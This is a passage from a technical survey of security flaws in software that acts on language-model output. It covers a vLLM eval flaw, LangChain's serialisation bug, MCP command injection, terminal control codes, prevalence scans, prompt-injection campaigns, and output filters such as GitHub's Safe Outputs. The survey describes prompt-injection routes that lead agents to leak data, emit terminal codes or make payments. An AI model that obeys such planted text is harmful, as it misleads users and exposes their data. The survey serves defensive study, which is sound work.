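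The third flaw was in vLLM's parser for the model Qwen3-Coder. The model's output was a tool call for the parser to read and wasn't meant to be a program.

Qwen3-Coder's parser has to convert each value from text into the right type, so that "2" becomes a number where the tool expects one. According to Miggo's *CVE-2025-9141*, if a value was not of a standard type and the parser couldn't read it as JSON, the parser passed it to `eval`. The programmer probably wanted to accept lists and other values written in Python's notation. Python has a separate function that reads such values without running anything, so the parser could have accepted them safely.

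OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026) rates the flaw 8.8. An attack was possible only if the server had automatic tool calling switched on, the server used this parser, and the tool's definition gave a parameter no type or an unrecognised one. According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-9141*, vLLM's developers merged the parser in July 2025 and released a patch on 20 August, the day the flaw became public. The fixed version is 0.10.1.1.

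The code would have run on the server that hosts the model, while the server was still turning the call into an object and before the harness received it. Even a harness that checks which tools a model may use, and with which arguments, would have checked too late.

Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* rates the flaw "important" rather than "critical" because an attacker needs a valid login. That makes sense for an attacker who types to the model directly. But an application often has its own login to the model server and sends the model web pages and emails that strangers wrote. A stranger with no login might have reached the parser through that text, so the rating may be a little low.

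These three flaws need different fixes because the programs differ in how much they need to run code. vLLM's parser didn't need to run any, so users lose almost nothing if `eval` is removed. LLMMathChain needed only arithmetic. Vanna's charting feature is harder to fix because its flexibility comes from letting the model write any chart code. Its developers could have the model pick a chart type and some columns from a fixed list, which would give up some of that flexibility, or they could keep the generated code and run it in a sandbox, as JFrog recommends.

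### A reserved word in LangChain's saved data

In December 2025, LangChain disclosed a serialisation flaw that involved no generated code. Serialisation converts the objects in a program's memory into text or simple data that the program can store or send, and loading that data turns it back into objects. LangChain does this in many places, including message histories, caches and the event streams that developers use to follow what an agent is doing.

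LangChain uses the reserved key "lc" to mark saved data that should be rebuilt as an object when loaded. Ordinary data could contain the same key, so the saving functions should have escaped it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026) explains that they didn't, so ordinary data with the right structure was loaded as a LangChain object.

The most common attack route was the extra fields in a model's response, which hold details alongside the text. A prompt injection could influence those fields, and normal features of LangChain would then save and reload them. An attacker did not need access to the stored data.

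The "lc" key sat among the ordinary data and only its name set it apart, so control was still in-band, now in the JSON's keys rather than in prose. A developer who had moved from searching prose to exchanging JSON could reasonably have felt safe, because everything stayed in typed fields throughout.

The loader accepted only classes (types of object) from a list of approved packages, but by default it filled in secrets from the application's environment variables when a loaded object referenced them. Cyata (2025), the security company that found the flaw, identified an approved class that contacts a server as soon as the loader creates an object from it, so a secret could be sent out even if the attacker never saw the model's reply. Running arbitrary code was harder because the application had to take a further step with the loaded object. Cyata suspected that loading alone could also run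 code, but did not find a way to do it.

The flaw remained in a widely studied library for two and a half years. Cyata's researcher had been examining the loading function, where one would expect the danger, but the mistake was in the saving function. As the researcher put it, the bug "was the absence of code", so a reviewer looking for a dangerous line would not have found one. LangChain paid $4,000 for the report; its previous rewards had not exceeded $125.

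LangChain fixed the flaw in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5, twenty days after the report. The saving functions now wrap any ordinary data that contains the reserved key. The loader now accepts fewer classes, no longer reads secrets from the environment by default, and blocks a kind of template that can run code. OSV rates the flaw 9.3. LangChain's JavaScript version had nearly the same problem, CVE-2025-68665.

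OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2564* (2026) describes a later flaw, rated 8.2, in older parts of LangChain that the stricter settings did not yet cover. These parts still loaded data with an overly broad list of approved objects.

### Tools that build commands

A tool call can pass through the parser and the harness correctly and still go wrong inside the tool. Many tools build an operating system command that contains the model's argument.

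The aws-mcp-server tool lets a model manage services on Amazon's cloud, AWS, through the Model Context Protocol. It comes from a vendor that GCVE (2025) lists as "alexei-led", not from Amazon. GCVE describes a command injection flaw that could let an attacker's prompt run any command on the computer hosting the server. The flaw has a severity score of 9.6 and affects versions before 1.3.0. Raul Onitza-Klugman of the security company Snyk found it, and an assessment attached to the record in May 2025 noted no exploitation.

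The official category for this flaw is a failure to neutralise special elements in an operating-system command. A shell treats certain punctuation marks as instructions, such as "end this command and start another". The model and the harness handle the argument as one string, but once the tool pastes it into a command, the shell may parse it as several commands. The usual fix is to avoid the shell and start the program directly, passing each argument as a separate item, which works for the same reason as a parameterised query.

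Checking commands against an allowlist is harder to get right. GitLab's *CVE-2026-5059* (2026) reports another command injection in an AWS server for MCP, this time in how it handles the list of allowed commands. A command filter is hard to get right for the same reason as the link filter that EchoLeak bypassed, and a shell's grammar is much more complicated than Markdown's.

Avoiding the shell doesn't remove all the risk, because the program being called also interprets its arguments. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw in how OpenAI's programming agent passed arguments to git, a tool for tracking changes to code. The victim had to open a malicious folder, so the attack didn't depend on anything the model wrote. OpenAI has fixed the flaw.

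### Control codes in the terminal

Many programming agents run in a terminal, the text window in which developers type commands. A program controls the terminal by printing to it. Most characters appear on the screen, but an invisible one called "escape" marks the start of a control sequence, which can change the colour, move the cursor or clear the screen. This is a pure form of in-band control and is decades older than language models.

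Leon Derczynski, a security researcher, showed in 2024 that language models can output the escape character. A week later, Rehberger explored the consequences in *Terminal DiLLMa*, published on Embrace The Red. He wrote a small program that sent a file or web page to OpenAI's GPT-4o and printed the model's summary in the terminal. Instructions planted in a web page led the model to include control sequences in its summary, which made the terminal change colours, clear the screen and beep.

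Some terminals let printed text write to the user's clipboard, which is more serious than making the terminal beep. If the user then pastes that text into the terminal, it may run as a command. Most of the terminals Rehberger tried prevented this by removing the final line break, but some did not.

Terminals can also leak data. Several support clickable links, and the model can put private text into a link's address, as it can in a chat window. VS Code's terminal asked for confirmation before opening a link. Rehberger also showed a zero-click leak, in which printed text made one terminal program look up an address on the network.

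The terminal is the deputy in all these cases, and it uses the user's clipboard and network connection. Rehberger's tests used a program built for the purpose, so they show what terminals will do with a model's output but provide little evidence of how many real products passed it on unfiltered.

Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025) found that Claude Code version 0.2.76 did not filter control sequences in tool descriptions or tool output.

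A simple remedy is to print control characters in a visible form. Rehberger's program has an option to do this, so that escape appears as `^[` and has no effect. Rehberger thinks applications should do this by default and allow control sequences only where they need them. Trail of Bits suggests replacing every escape character with a harmless placeholder, on the grounds that every sequence modern terminals recognise begins with that character.

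Bagabas's *fix(tui): escape ANSI escape sequences and control characters in tool* describes a change to the terminal agent Crush that displays control characters in tool calls as visible text. AtomCode, another terminal agent, deletes all of them except tabs and line breaks, according to the comments in Docs.rs' *atomcode-tuix 4.23.1*. The deleted characters include a second family that can start a sequence in place of the escape character. Displaying the characters lets a user see that something odd was there, while deleting them leaves text that is easier to read.

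Either approach also disables harmless uses, such as the clickable links that people like. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.136 Release Guide*, reports that OpenAI's terminal agent used to show web addresses as plain text, which users had to copy and paste. Since June 2026, the program has made these addresses clickable by putting its own control sequences around them, so the model supplies only the address.

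A program that builds terminal links from text it didn't write has to clean that text first. Claude HUD, an add-on for Claude Code, built links from folder and branch names without removing control characters. OSV's *CVE-2026-47090* (2026) explains that a specially chosen name could therefore send arbitrary codes to the terminal. The flaw has a severity score of only 2.4, and the developers have patched it.

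Claude Code has a tidier arrangement for hooks, the scripts that users attach to the agent. According to claudekit's *claude-code-2-1-141*, a hook can now put a control sequence in a field named `terminalSequence`. Anthropic added the field so that background scripts could send notifications and ring the terminal bell, but it also serves as a small structured channel for terminal codes.

When an agent's interface runs in a browser, the risk comes from HTML and scripts in its output rather than terminal codes. PointGuard AI's *OpenCode AI UI Turns Chat Output Into Code (CVE-2026-22813)* describes a critical flaw in the programming agent OpenCode, disclosed in January 2026. OpenCode displayed HTML from the model without sanitising it, so scripts in a reply could run in the agent's web interface. Because that interface can control the agent on the user's own computer, such a script could do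 more harm than in an ordinary chat window. PointGuard AI knew of no attacks using the flaw.

### Data at one stage, code at the next

In each of these cases, a value passed through at least one program as plain data before another program treated it as instructions.

| Where | The value | What treated it as instructions | Whose authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain's maths component | The model's working for a sum | Python's `exec` | The application's |
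| Vanna.AI | Code for a chart | Python's `exec` | The application's |
| vLLM | An argument in a tool call | Python's `eval` | The model server's |
| LangChain's saved data | Extra fields in a model's response | LangChain's loader | The application's, including its secrets |
| aws-mcp-server | An argument in a tool call | The operating system | The account running the server |
| Terminal agents | The text of a reply or a tool's output | The terminal | The user's |

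*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) calls such flaws "output-to-execution" vulnerabilities. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian argue that the flaw is usually in the component that receives the model's output, which would have been unsafe with any untrusted text. In these cases the model passes along an outsider's text, and the component treats that text as trusted because it came from the model.

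One example shows how small the mistake can be. A template engine fills in the blanks in a document, such as the name in "Dear customer", and can also evaluate expressions written in the document itself. An application gave the engine the model's reply as the document, so the engine could evaluate any expressions in the reply. If the developer had supplied the reply as the value for a blank, the engine would have printed it without evaluating it.

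The choice of model affects how often an attack works. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a web application called TicketOracle and tried five ways of making its server send requests it shouldn't, using seven models. The models differed substantially in how easily they complied. A developer could therefore reduce the risk by choosing a more resistant model, but the unsafe component would remain when someone replaced that model with a cheaper one.

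It is sometimes reasonable for a program to run what a model writes. People use programming agents because they write and run code, and developers who choose to run that code can also sandbox it and limit its credentials. vLLM's developers never decided that a tool's argument should be a program, so they had no reason to sandbox the parser.

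## Surveys and counts: how common these flaws are

A disclosure shows that one product had a flaw when someone tested it, but not how widespread the flaw is. Researchers have scanned thousands of programs to estimate how many are affected, and security companies have counted injected prompts to estimate how often attackers try to exploit such flaws. Hardly anyone has retested old fixes to see whether they still work.

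### The first survey

In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) searched for software that runs a model's output as code. They traced backwards from dangerous functions, such as Python's `exec`, through the source code of 11 frameworks to find which public features could reach them. They found 20 flaws, 19 of which allowed remote code execution (RCE), which means running code on someone else's computer. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17.

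They then looked for apps built on the flawed features. A GitHub search for six of these features returned 453 projects, but only 24 led to a working public app they could test. They found 27 more by searching app directories and social networks for similar descriptions. They attacked all 51 apps and succeeded against 17, and in 14 cases they could take full control of the server.

Liu and colleagues picked these apps because they looked vulnerable, so the figure is a success rate among apps that were already suspect. It doesn't mean that a third of all LLM apps are vulnerable. The figure also includes 13 apps that were too broken to attack.

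The attacks succeeded against 14 of the 24 apps whose code the researchers had found on GitHub, but only 3 of the 27 others. Being able to read the code helps an attacker, but 9 of the 27 did not run code at all, so the gap is weak evidence about whether keeping code secret protects an app.

In the survey, Liu and colleagues also found a way around LlamaIndex's earlier attempt to fix its flaw.

### Scans of tool servers

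More recent scans cover far more software. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) studied MCP servers, which offer tools to models. Between April and July 2025, they collected 17,972 candidate projects from GitHub and four online directories. Removing dead links, duplicates and projects without tools left 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools. Their scanner, SCAN-MCP, combines ordinary code analysis with a language model's judgement. It produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws.

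To see how many of the scanner's reports were real, the researchers drew a random sample of 100 servers that matched the full collection's mix of sources and programming languages. The scanner had made 150 reports about these servers. The researchers tried each reported attack in an isolated virtual machine and confirmed 124 of them (83%).

Zha and colleagues warn against reading the full total as a measure of prevalence, partly because several reports may describe the same defect. Applying that rate to the total gives about 22,000 flaws, but this figure may count some defects more than once. Flaws can also cluster. The 19 confirmed attacks that used several tools in sequence all came from nine servers.

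About a third of the reports are injection flaws, where a tool treats text as instructions. Slightly more are access control flaws, such as a tool being able to read more files than it should.

Zha and colleagues also ran other scanners on the same 100 servers and applied the same test to their reports:

| Scanner | Reports | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 141 | 27 |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 191 | 70 |
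| Cisco's mcp-scanner | 2 | 0 |
| A language model given the raw code | 126 | 64 |
| SCAN-MCP | 150 | 124 |

In the mode that Zha and colleagues used, Cisco's scanner checks whether a tool does what its description says. A tool can match its description and still be dangerous, so someone who ran only this scanner might conclude that the servers were fine.

SCAN-MCP did best in a comparison that its own developers ran, but it also missed many flaws. It and Tencent's scanner together found 148 confirmed flaws that involved a single tool, but both scanners found only 27 of these. Because the overlap is so small, both probably missed many others.

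Scans of published code also can't show which servers people run. *Exposed by Design* (2026) instead searched the internet for live MCP servers. In July 2026, it found about 640 and fully tested 414. Two months earlier, the internet-scanning company Censys had estimated more than 21,000 MCP-related endpoints, so the tested servers may be only about 2% of the total, and presumably the ones easiest to find. Such a search also misses servers that run on a developer's own computer.

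### A scan of GitHub workflows

*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) is the most useful scan for estimating how often software acts on a model's text. Wang, Hou and colleagues listed AI-assisted actions, which are reusable components for GitHub's automated jobs, or workflows. They then collected 13,392 public workflows that used these actions, from 10,792 code repositories. Their program traced strangers' text, such as an issue's title, into a model's prompt, and traced the model's reply into any later script that used it.

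The program flagged 519 flaws. The researchers reviewed each by hand and judged 496 exploitable. These were in 440 repositories, about 4% of the total. This is the closest available estimate of prevalence, though it covers only public projects that use AI in this way.

The 4% could be too high, because the researchers judged exploitability by reviewing the workflows rather than attacking them, and a model might refuse to follow the planted text. It could also be too low, because when they checked 400 alerts that only other scanners had raised, they found 13 real flaws that their own program had missed.

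In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) ran attacks in live GitHub workflows, using temporary test repositories. They tested eleven attack scenarios across five workflows from four AI providers. Two attacks that used planted configuration files also worked on GitLab and Hugging Face. This is good evidence that such attacks aren't confined to one platform, but the researchers chose the five workflows, so the results don't measure how common the flaw is.

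Wang and colleagues found 881 workflows in their scan that let strangers' text reach a model or a later script in a risky way, but 362 of them had an effective guard, such as a rule about who could start the job. The reusable action supplied a guard in 335 of the 362, while the project's own developers had added one to the workflow in only 56 (some had both). Safe defaults therefore prevented far more flaws than individual developers' caution did, yet only 21 of the 1,033 actions the researchers examined had an explicit control over who could trigger them.

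Many of the flaws were also related. GitHub's `ai-inference` action, which sends a prompt to a model and returns the reply, accounted for 393 of the 496 flaws. Maintainers responded about 26 of the flaws, and seven of those were in files named `summary.yml`, which suggests that people had copied a common template. Fixing one template could have prevented many of these flaws.

A workflow in one of OWASP's own projects passed a model's output to a script unsafely, even though OWASP publishes the warning about improper output handling. OWASP has since fixed the workflow.

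Known flaws can stay open for a long time. Other people had already reported 153 of the 496 flaws, but the projects hadn't fixed them when Wang and colleagues looked. The rest were hard to report. The researchers prioritized 187 new flaws in projects that seemed to be in use, but 102 of the repositories had no private way to receive a report.

### What attackers have tried

The harm these flaws cause also depends on how often people plant hostile text. The counts from 2026 all show that this is happening and increasing, but they measure quite different things.

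Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for text aimed at AI agents. The archive adds two to three billion pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Google's detections of malicious text rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Most of the text it found was unsophisticated and seemed to come from individual website authors running experiments or playing pranks. Of the data-theft prompts that researchers published in 2025, Google wrote that attackers "have yet not productionized this research at scale", as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*.

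This is somewhat reassuring, but a search of public web pages doesn't cover emails, and EchoLeak began with an email. Google also notes that Common Crawl leaves out the major social media sites. Searches for giveaway phrases, such as the "If you are an LLM" that Help Net Security mentions, can also miss attacks, because the EchoLeak email never mentioned AI.

Some of the planted text isn't an attack on users. Help Net Security's examples include instructions meant to stop AI agents from retrieving a site's content. The academic study *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) similarly describes a growing tension between automated readers and the websites they use. A raw count of injected prompts would therefore include some that website owners wrote to keep AI agents away.

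In its *AI Security Report 2026*, the security company Check Point reports that detections of "longer malicious payloads" rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. Check Point treats length as a sign of indirect injection, because hostile text that arrives in a document or web page tends to be longer. But someone can also type or paste a long malicious prompt directly.

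Check Point's *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape*, which promotes the report, turns this into the headline "Indirect Prompt Injections Rose Fivefold In 3 Months", a stronger claim than the measurement supports. The report's summary doesn't describe the sensors, so readers can't tell whose prompts they cover, or whether the rise came from more attacks, new customers or a better detector. Check Point sells protection against these threats, so it benefits if the rise sounds alarming.

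Zscaler, another security company, found only two campaigns but describes them in more detail in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. In one, fake software documentation told AI agents to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error. In the other, a site imitating the cryptocurrency service DeBank told agents to rank it as the official DeBank site.

Zscaler then built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, and tested it with 26 models in a sandbox. Four models made the payment. Two misjudged the fake DeBank site in at least one version of the test, but none did when they could also see the real site. Zscaler calls this "measurable real-world impact", which overstates the result, because no real money was at risk and the agent had no spending limit. The post also names a Zscaler product that detects the threat.

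The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received some payments, but SC Media reports that none were for the small amount the site requested. The payments may have come from earlier scams, so there is no good evidence that this campaign fooled any agent outside the laboratory.

An attack succeeds only if an agent reads the page, the model follows the instructions, and the resulting text reaches a program that will act on it and has the necessary permission. Google's count covers only planted text. Zscaler's test shows what some models do after reading such text when they already have a payment tool. To count successful attacks, researchers would need records from the chat windows, code hosts and harnesses that carried out the commands, and vendors rarely publish those. Attacks do sometimes succeed, as the theft of Cline's publishing token showed, but none of these figures gives a success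 rate.

### What the CVE catalogue leaves out

One way to avoid these difficulties is to count entries in the CVE catalogue of known flaws. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) did this for MCP. It collected 119 records that might be relevant, a task made harder by the abbreviation's other meanings, and confirmed 24 by February 2026. Most were high or critical in severity, and command injection was among the most common types.

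Zha and colleagues confirmed 124 flaws in a sample of only 100 MCP servers, so the catalogue is clearly missing most of the flaws. However, the two studies used different criteria, and many small projects may never have had a user to warn.

Vendors also disagree about what belongs in the CVE catalogue. Anthropic, Google and GitHub all paid the researchers behind the Comment and Control attacks on their GitHub agents, but none of them assigned a CVE, so the attacks don't appear in the catalogue.

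Microsoft, which owns GitHub, did assign an identifier, CVE-2026-21520, to a prompt injection flaw that could leak data from Copilot Studio, its hosted service for building agents, as it had earlier for EchoLeak. Two parts of one company have thus treated leaks caused by planted text differently, and comparing vendors by CVE count makes the more open one look worse.

The usual reason for not giving hosted services CVEs is that the vendor fixes the flaw on its own servers and customers have nothing to install. By that reasoning, the GitHub agents needed CVEs more than Copilot Studio did, because projects can keep running an old version of an agent's action.

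Smaller projects are not much more consistent about CVEs. Wang and colleagues received responses on 26 flaws. When they wrote their paper, two of those flaws had a CVE and seven more were waiting for one.

CVE identifiers are also an uneven unit for counting flaws. Liu and colleagues list three vulnerable LangChain functions under one CVE, while Vanna's question-answering function appears in two, CVE-2024-5565 and CVE-2024-5826, which seem to describe much the same problem.

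### Counting by prompt or by parser

Even with a complete record, the total would depend on what is counted. McHugh's classification starts from the injected prompt and lists the program that finally acts on the output only as an optional detail of the payload, called the "sink". This suits analysts who want to recognise the same attacker behind differently worded prompts.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian sort attacks by the component that receives the model's output, such as a database, browser, template engine or shell. They describe eight types, but they constructed three of these by analogy with documented scenarios, so not all eight are known problems. They also leave out attacks that make a program run generated code, because other researchers had covered them. Their scheme therefore excludes most of the flaws that Liu and colleagues found.

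The table shows how some of the cases would count under each approach.

| Case | Counting injected prompts | Counting parser failures |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak's image leak | Yes | Yes |
| Credentials leaked in the Comment and Control attacks | Yes | No, the tools ran as intended |
| The fake DeBank site | Yes | No, the aim was to mislead the model |
| vLLM running a tool's argument as code | Only if someone planted the text | Yes |
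| The Java bot that answered "/Erik" | No | Yes |

Wang and colleagues' scan found 496 flaws in a single set of workflows. In 103 of them, a stranger's text reached the prompt of an agent that could act on it directly. In 419, the text could influence a model's reply that a later script then used. Both were true of 26 flaws. Someone who checked only the agent's prompt would have missed 393 of the 496.

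The four other scanners that Wang and colleagues tried stopped at the prompt, and none found more than 78 of the 496. In many of the workflows they missed, a model without tools wrote text, such as a label for an issue, and an ordinary script used it. A workflow could therefore have one of these flaws even if its developer had kept powerful tools away from the model.

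## Cleaning model output: documented filters and their record

A team that posts an agent's comments on GitHub can't change which strings GitHub acts on, but it can sanitise the output by changing the comments before posting them. Related defences leave the text alone and restrict what a browser fetches when displaying it.

### Six defences applied to the picnic reply

The model's reply about the picnic contained a picture of the map, a mention of Alex and a GitLab slash command. A filter can make all three harmless, but the reply becomes somewhat less useful to the people planning the picnic.

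Escaping keeps every visible character. In Markdown, it puts a backslash before the special ones:

```
Before: ![Map of the park](https://example.com/map.png)
After:  \!\[Map of the park\](https://example.com/map.png)
```

Escaping the image's Markdown makes the chat window show the line as plain text, so the team no longer sees the picture. On GitHub, the address would still become a clickable link, because GitHub's Markdown turns bare web addresses into links. HTML needs different escaping. A programmer's `List<int>` has to become `List&lt;int&gt;`, or the browser will treat `<int>` as a tag and hide it. If someone sends the HTML version as a plain-text email, the recipient sees `&lt;` in the middle of the code.

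Escaping everything destroys all formatting, so developers often escape only the HTML, which preserves tables, links and code blocks. The security company Escape recommends this for chat windows and points out that react-markdown, a popular component for displaying Markdown, does it by default. Most teams only have to remove the add-on that turned raw HTML back on.

A filter can also remove the syntax altogether:

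```
Before: ![Map of the park](https://example.com/map.png)
After:  Map of the park
```

Removing the address entirely is safer when several programs will read the text, because none of them can then fetch it, but the reader can't recover it either. Deleting something from the middle of a string can also join the pieces on either side into new syntax, so a careful filter repeats the removal until nothing changes.

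An allowlist of domains is more selective. If the team permits only github.com, its filter keeps one of these links and disables the other:

```
Before: [Map](https://example.com/map), [sign-up sheet](https://github.com/team/picnic)
After:  Map (link removed), [sign-up sheet](https://github.com/team/picnic)
```

The filter prevents the browser from loading outside images, the reader from following outside links, or both, depending on what it checks. It causes little disruption for a team whose links mostly stay on one site, but it would remove most of the references from an agent's research summaries.

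A content security policy makes a similar choice in the browser and leaves the reply unchanged. A chat page might send this rule:

```
Content-Security-Policy: img-src 'self' https://images.example.org
```

The browser would then refuse to fetch the map. It applies the rule after parsing the page, so it doesn't matter how the model wrote the image, which is an advantage over a text filter. But the rule covers only images on that page. It doesn't stop a reader from clicking a link, and it has no effect once someone copies the reply into an email.

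An image proxy fetches pictures on the reader's behalf:

```
Before: https://example.com/map.png
After:  https://proxy.example.org/<signature>/<encoded address>
```

With a proxy, the picture still appears and example.com never sees the reader's network address. However, the proxy has to request the original address, including any private text the model put in it, so without further checks that text still reaches example.com.

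Requiring signed picture addresses helps, but CamoLeak showed that the order of requests for signed pictures can still carry data. An attacker with N valid addresses to choose from can leak up to log₂ N bits per request, so 64 addresses allow up to 6 bits, or about one letter. Limiting the number of pictures per reply therefore caps how much each reply can leak, though very few pictures are enough to leak a short password.

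Mentions are easier to deal with. A filter can put the name in code formatting or insert a space after the at-sign:

```
Before: @alex is bringing the food.
After:  `@alex` is bringing the food.
After:  @ alex is bringing the food.
```

Either change stops GitHub's notification system from recognising the mention. The cost is that nobody tells Alex about the food.

### The five stages in GitHub Agentic Workflows

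GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) introduces the design of GitHub Agentic Workflows, in which the agent has read-only access and a separate job posts the agent's comments. That job cleans the text before posting it.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) sets out how. Version 1.21.0, a working draft from May, requires five stages in this order:

1. **Null bytes.** The filter deletes these invisible characters, which can make some programs stop reading a string too early.
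2. **Links.** It extracts the domain from each Markdown link. If the workflow has an allowlist and the domain isn't on it, a notice that the address was redacted replaces the address. The link's visible text stays.
3. **Images.** It checks the address of each Markdown image against the same allowlist.
4. **HTML.** For some fields, it removes tags that can run code or embed other pages, along with attributes that run code when someone clicks or when a picture fails to load. It keeps harmless tags, such as those for collapsible sections.
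5. **Code.** It must not run code blocks or evaluate template expressions, and it must leave code blocks exactly as they are.

The fifth stage, called "Command Injection Prevention", is a rule about how the filter itself behaves. It does not change the text and is unrelated to slash commands.

The whole process skips code blocks, inline code, and the footers and metadata that the system adds. Exempting code makes sense on a site for programmers, because an agent may need to quote a web address exactly, and GitHub doesn't load images or notify people from inside code formatting. The exemption is safe only if the filter and GitHub use the same rules for where each piece of code begins and ends.

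The filter logs every address it redacts. Developers can check the log to see why links have disappeared or whether an agent has been trying to contact strange websites.

Wildcards in the allowlist need care. One of GitHub's examples permits `*.github.io`, which covers the free websites GitHub hosts for its users. Anyone can publish a page there, so a link that passes this check may still lead to a stranger's page.

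### A second list, with seven steps

The five stages don't cover slash commands or mentions of people. Another part of the same document includes both in a different sequence of seven steps. The filter first normalises the text's characters, then checks each address's protocol and then its domain. After that, it handles commands and then mentions, tidies the Markdown, and cuts off text that is too long.

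Normalising has to come first so that the later steps search the text that GitHub will receive. It deletes invisible characters and converts different encodings of the same letter into one form.

For commands, the filter looks for a slash and a word at the very beginning of the text and adds a backslash:

```
Before: /close this issue
After:  \/close this issue
```

Adding a backslash before the slash is a very simple defence. GitHub's Markdown hides the backslash, so people see the original words, but a bot that reads the raw comment finds a backslash where it expected a slash.

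The filter checks each mentioned name against a list of permitted names and inserts a space into any that are not on it. It does not change commands or mentions inside code blocks.

GitHub also requires the filter to be idempotent, which means that cleaning a text twice must give the same result as cleaning it once:

sanitize(sanitize(x)) = sanitize(x)

Running the filter a second time on its own output catches cases where a deletion creates new syntax, because the second pass would change the text again. An unchanged result doesn't prove that the text is safe, since a filter that did nothing would also pass.

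### Ten mentions and fifty links

The specification also limits each comment to 10 mentions, 50 links and 65,536 characters, including the footer. If an agent writes a comment with 15 mentions, the tool rejects the whole comment and returns an error with the limit, the actual count and how to fix the comment. The agent can then try again. The job that posts comments repeats the check in case something has bypassed the tool.

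The tool's description includes these limits, so the agent sees them in advance. A workflow file in Apache CloudStack's repository contains the same description and numbers, so the limits have reached at least one well-known project outside GitHub.

The limits work against spam and loops but do little against a targeted attack. An attacker needs only one link to leak a password, and a single mention of a GitHub team can notify everyone in it.

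### What the current documentation adds

The rules for mentions have become more detailed. According to the current version of GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the filter always allows a mention of the person who opened the issue, pull request or discussion that the agent is replying to. This exception is sensible because GitHub normally notifies that person about replies anyway.

A project can also permit mentions of everyone in a chosen team, but looking up a team's members requires a credential. In version 1.29.8 of GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (October 2026), the agent's job leaves all mentions in place, and the job that posts the comment looks up the team's members and filters the mentions. The agent never has access to the credential, and the software must refuse any request to give it write permission.

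The documentation describes an option that removes code formatting from closing keywords, such as "Closes #123", in an agent's text. The formatting stops GitHub from acting on the phrase, and removing it lets GitHub close the issue. An earlier copy of the filter's code, on a site run by Libre-Chip, instead adds code formatting to such phrases. A project needs the option if it wants its agent's merged changes to close issues, but the option also lets anyone who can influence the agent's text choose which issue closes.

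The October specification still includes a filter that escapes slash commands at the start of a comment with a backslash. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* also lists the rule that comments from the default bot account don't start other workflows. Projects that this rule doesn't cover depend more on the backslash.

Developers can now change the limit of 50 links. The count includes repeated addresses but not those in the footer. The comment tool also rejects obvious placeholders such as "test", which would have blocked the stray test comments that GitLab's agent posted.

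An older version of GitHub's *Safe Outputs* also describes an optional filter setting that turns issue references such as `#123` into inline code. GitHub normally adds an entry to an issue's timeline when a comment mentions its number. The code formatting keeps the number readable and stops an agent from filling issue timelines with these entries.

The filter removes HTML comments, which agents could have used to store information invisibly for their next run, such as the last change they reviewed. GitHub instead provides a separate field for this data and publishes its contents as visible, structured text.

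### Filters that other companies document

Google described its defences for Gemini in June 2025, two days after the disclosure of EchoLeak. Gemini's Markdown sanitiser doesn't display images with outside addresses, so Google reasonably considered Gemini immune to EchoLeak's image route. For links, Google removes addresses that its Safe Browsing service considers suspicious, but this check can miss an address that an attacker has just registered.

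Microsoft has documented several defences for Copilot. It marks outside text so the model can tell it apart from the user's request, and runs a classifier to detect planted instructions. It also blocks known ways of leaking data, such as Markdown images, with fixed rules that don't depend on the model's judgement. These rules are weak against methods that aren't yet known. SearchLeak and ReLeak both got data out of Copilot after Microsoft had published this account.

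In January 2026, OpenAI explained how it checks web addresses before an agent opens them by itself. It keeps an index of public addresses, built by a crawler that has no access to users' conversations. If the exact address is in the index, the agent may open it. If not, the agent looks for another source, or the user sees a warning and decides whether to open the address.

The check works because an address that was public before a conversation began can't have been written to contain something the user said in that conversation. OpenAI preferred this to a list of trusted domains partly because trusted sites often redirect visitors elsewhere. The drawback is that pages no crawler has seen, such as a new article or a private sharing link, also fail the check. OpenAI also warns that a public address may still lead to a page with hostile instructions, so the check protects the user's data but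 doesn't prevent the page from misleading the agent.

Slack's rules for developers are older and simpler. Slack puts its own commands in angle brackets, including one that notifies everyone in a channel. Before posting outside text, an app should replace three characters: the ampersand and the two angle brackets.

```
Before: Lunch for <!channel> in R&D
After:  Lunch for &lt;!channel&gt; in R&amp;D
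```

Slack then displays the words as written and notifies nobody. Unlike GitHub's filter, this replacement isn't idempotent. Escaping "R&D" twice makes Slack display `R&amp;D`, so only one program in the chain should do it, preferably the last one.

Escaping doesn't prevent link previews, because a plain web address usually contains none of the three escaped characters. Slack lets an app turn previews off for each message, which is a sensible precaution for an assistant that handles private data. Discord, another chat platform, lets an app send a separate list of which mentions may notify people, so nothing in the text can notify anyone who isn't on the list.

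Terminals need a different filter. LangChain's *sanitize control chars* documents a function that deletes invisible and direction-changing characters, then replaces the remaining control characters with spaces. By default, it also replaces line breaks, because an outsider could use them to add fake lines to a log. This default suits error messages but not text that needs its line breaks, such as a poem.

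Some companies also clean text on its way into the model. Zscaler's *Output Sanitization* covers the results that the company's MCP server returns to an agent. It turns links into plain text, so `[here](address)` becomes `here (address)`. Anyone reading the result can then see the address, but a program that makes bare addresses clickable would restore the link.

### When the filter and the destination disagree

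All text filters have the same basic weakness. Let A be the set of actions that a developer is willing to permit. For any text x, let Q(x) be the actions the filter recognises in it, and P(x) the actions the destination actually takes. The filter changes the text until

Q(x) ⊆ A

but what the developer needs is

P(x) ⊆ A

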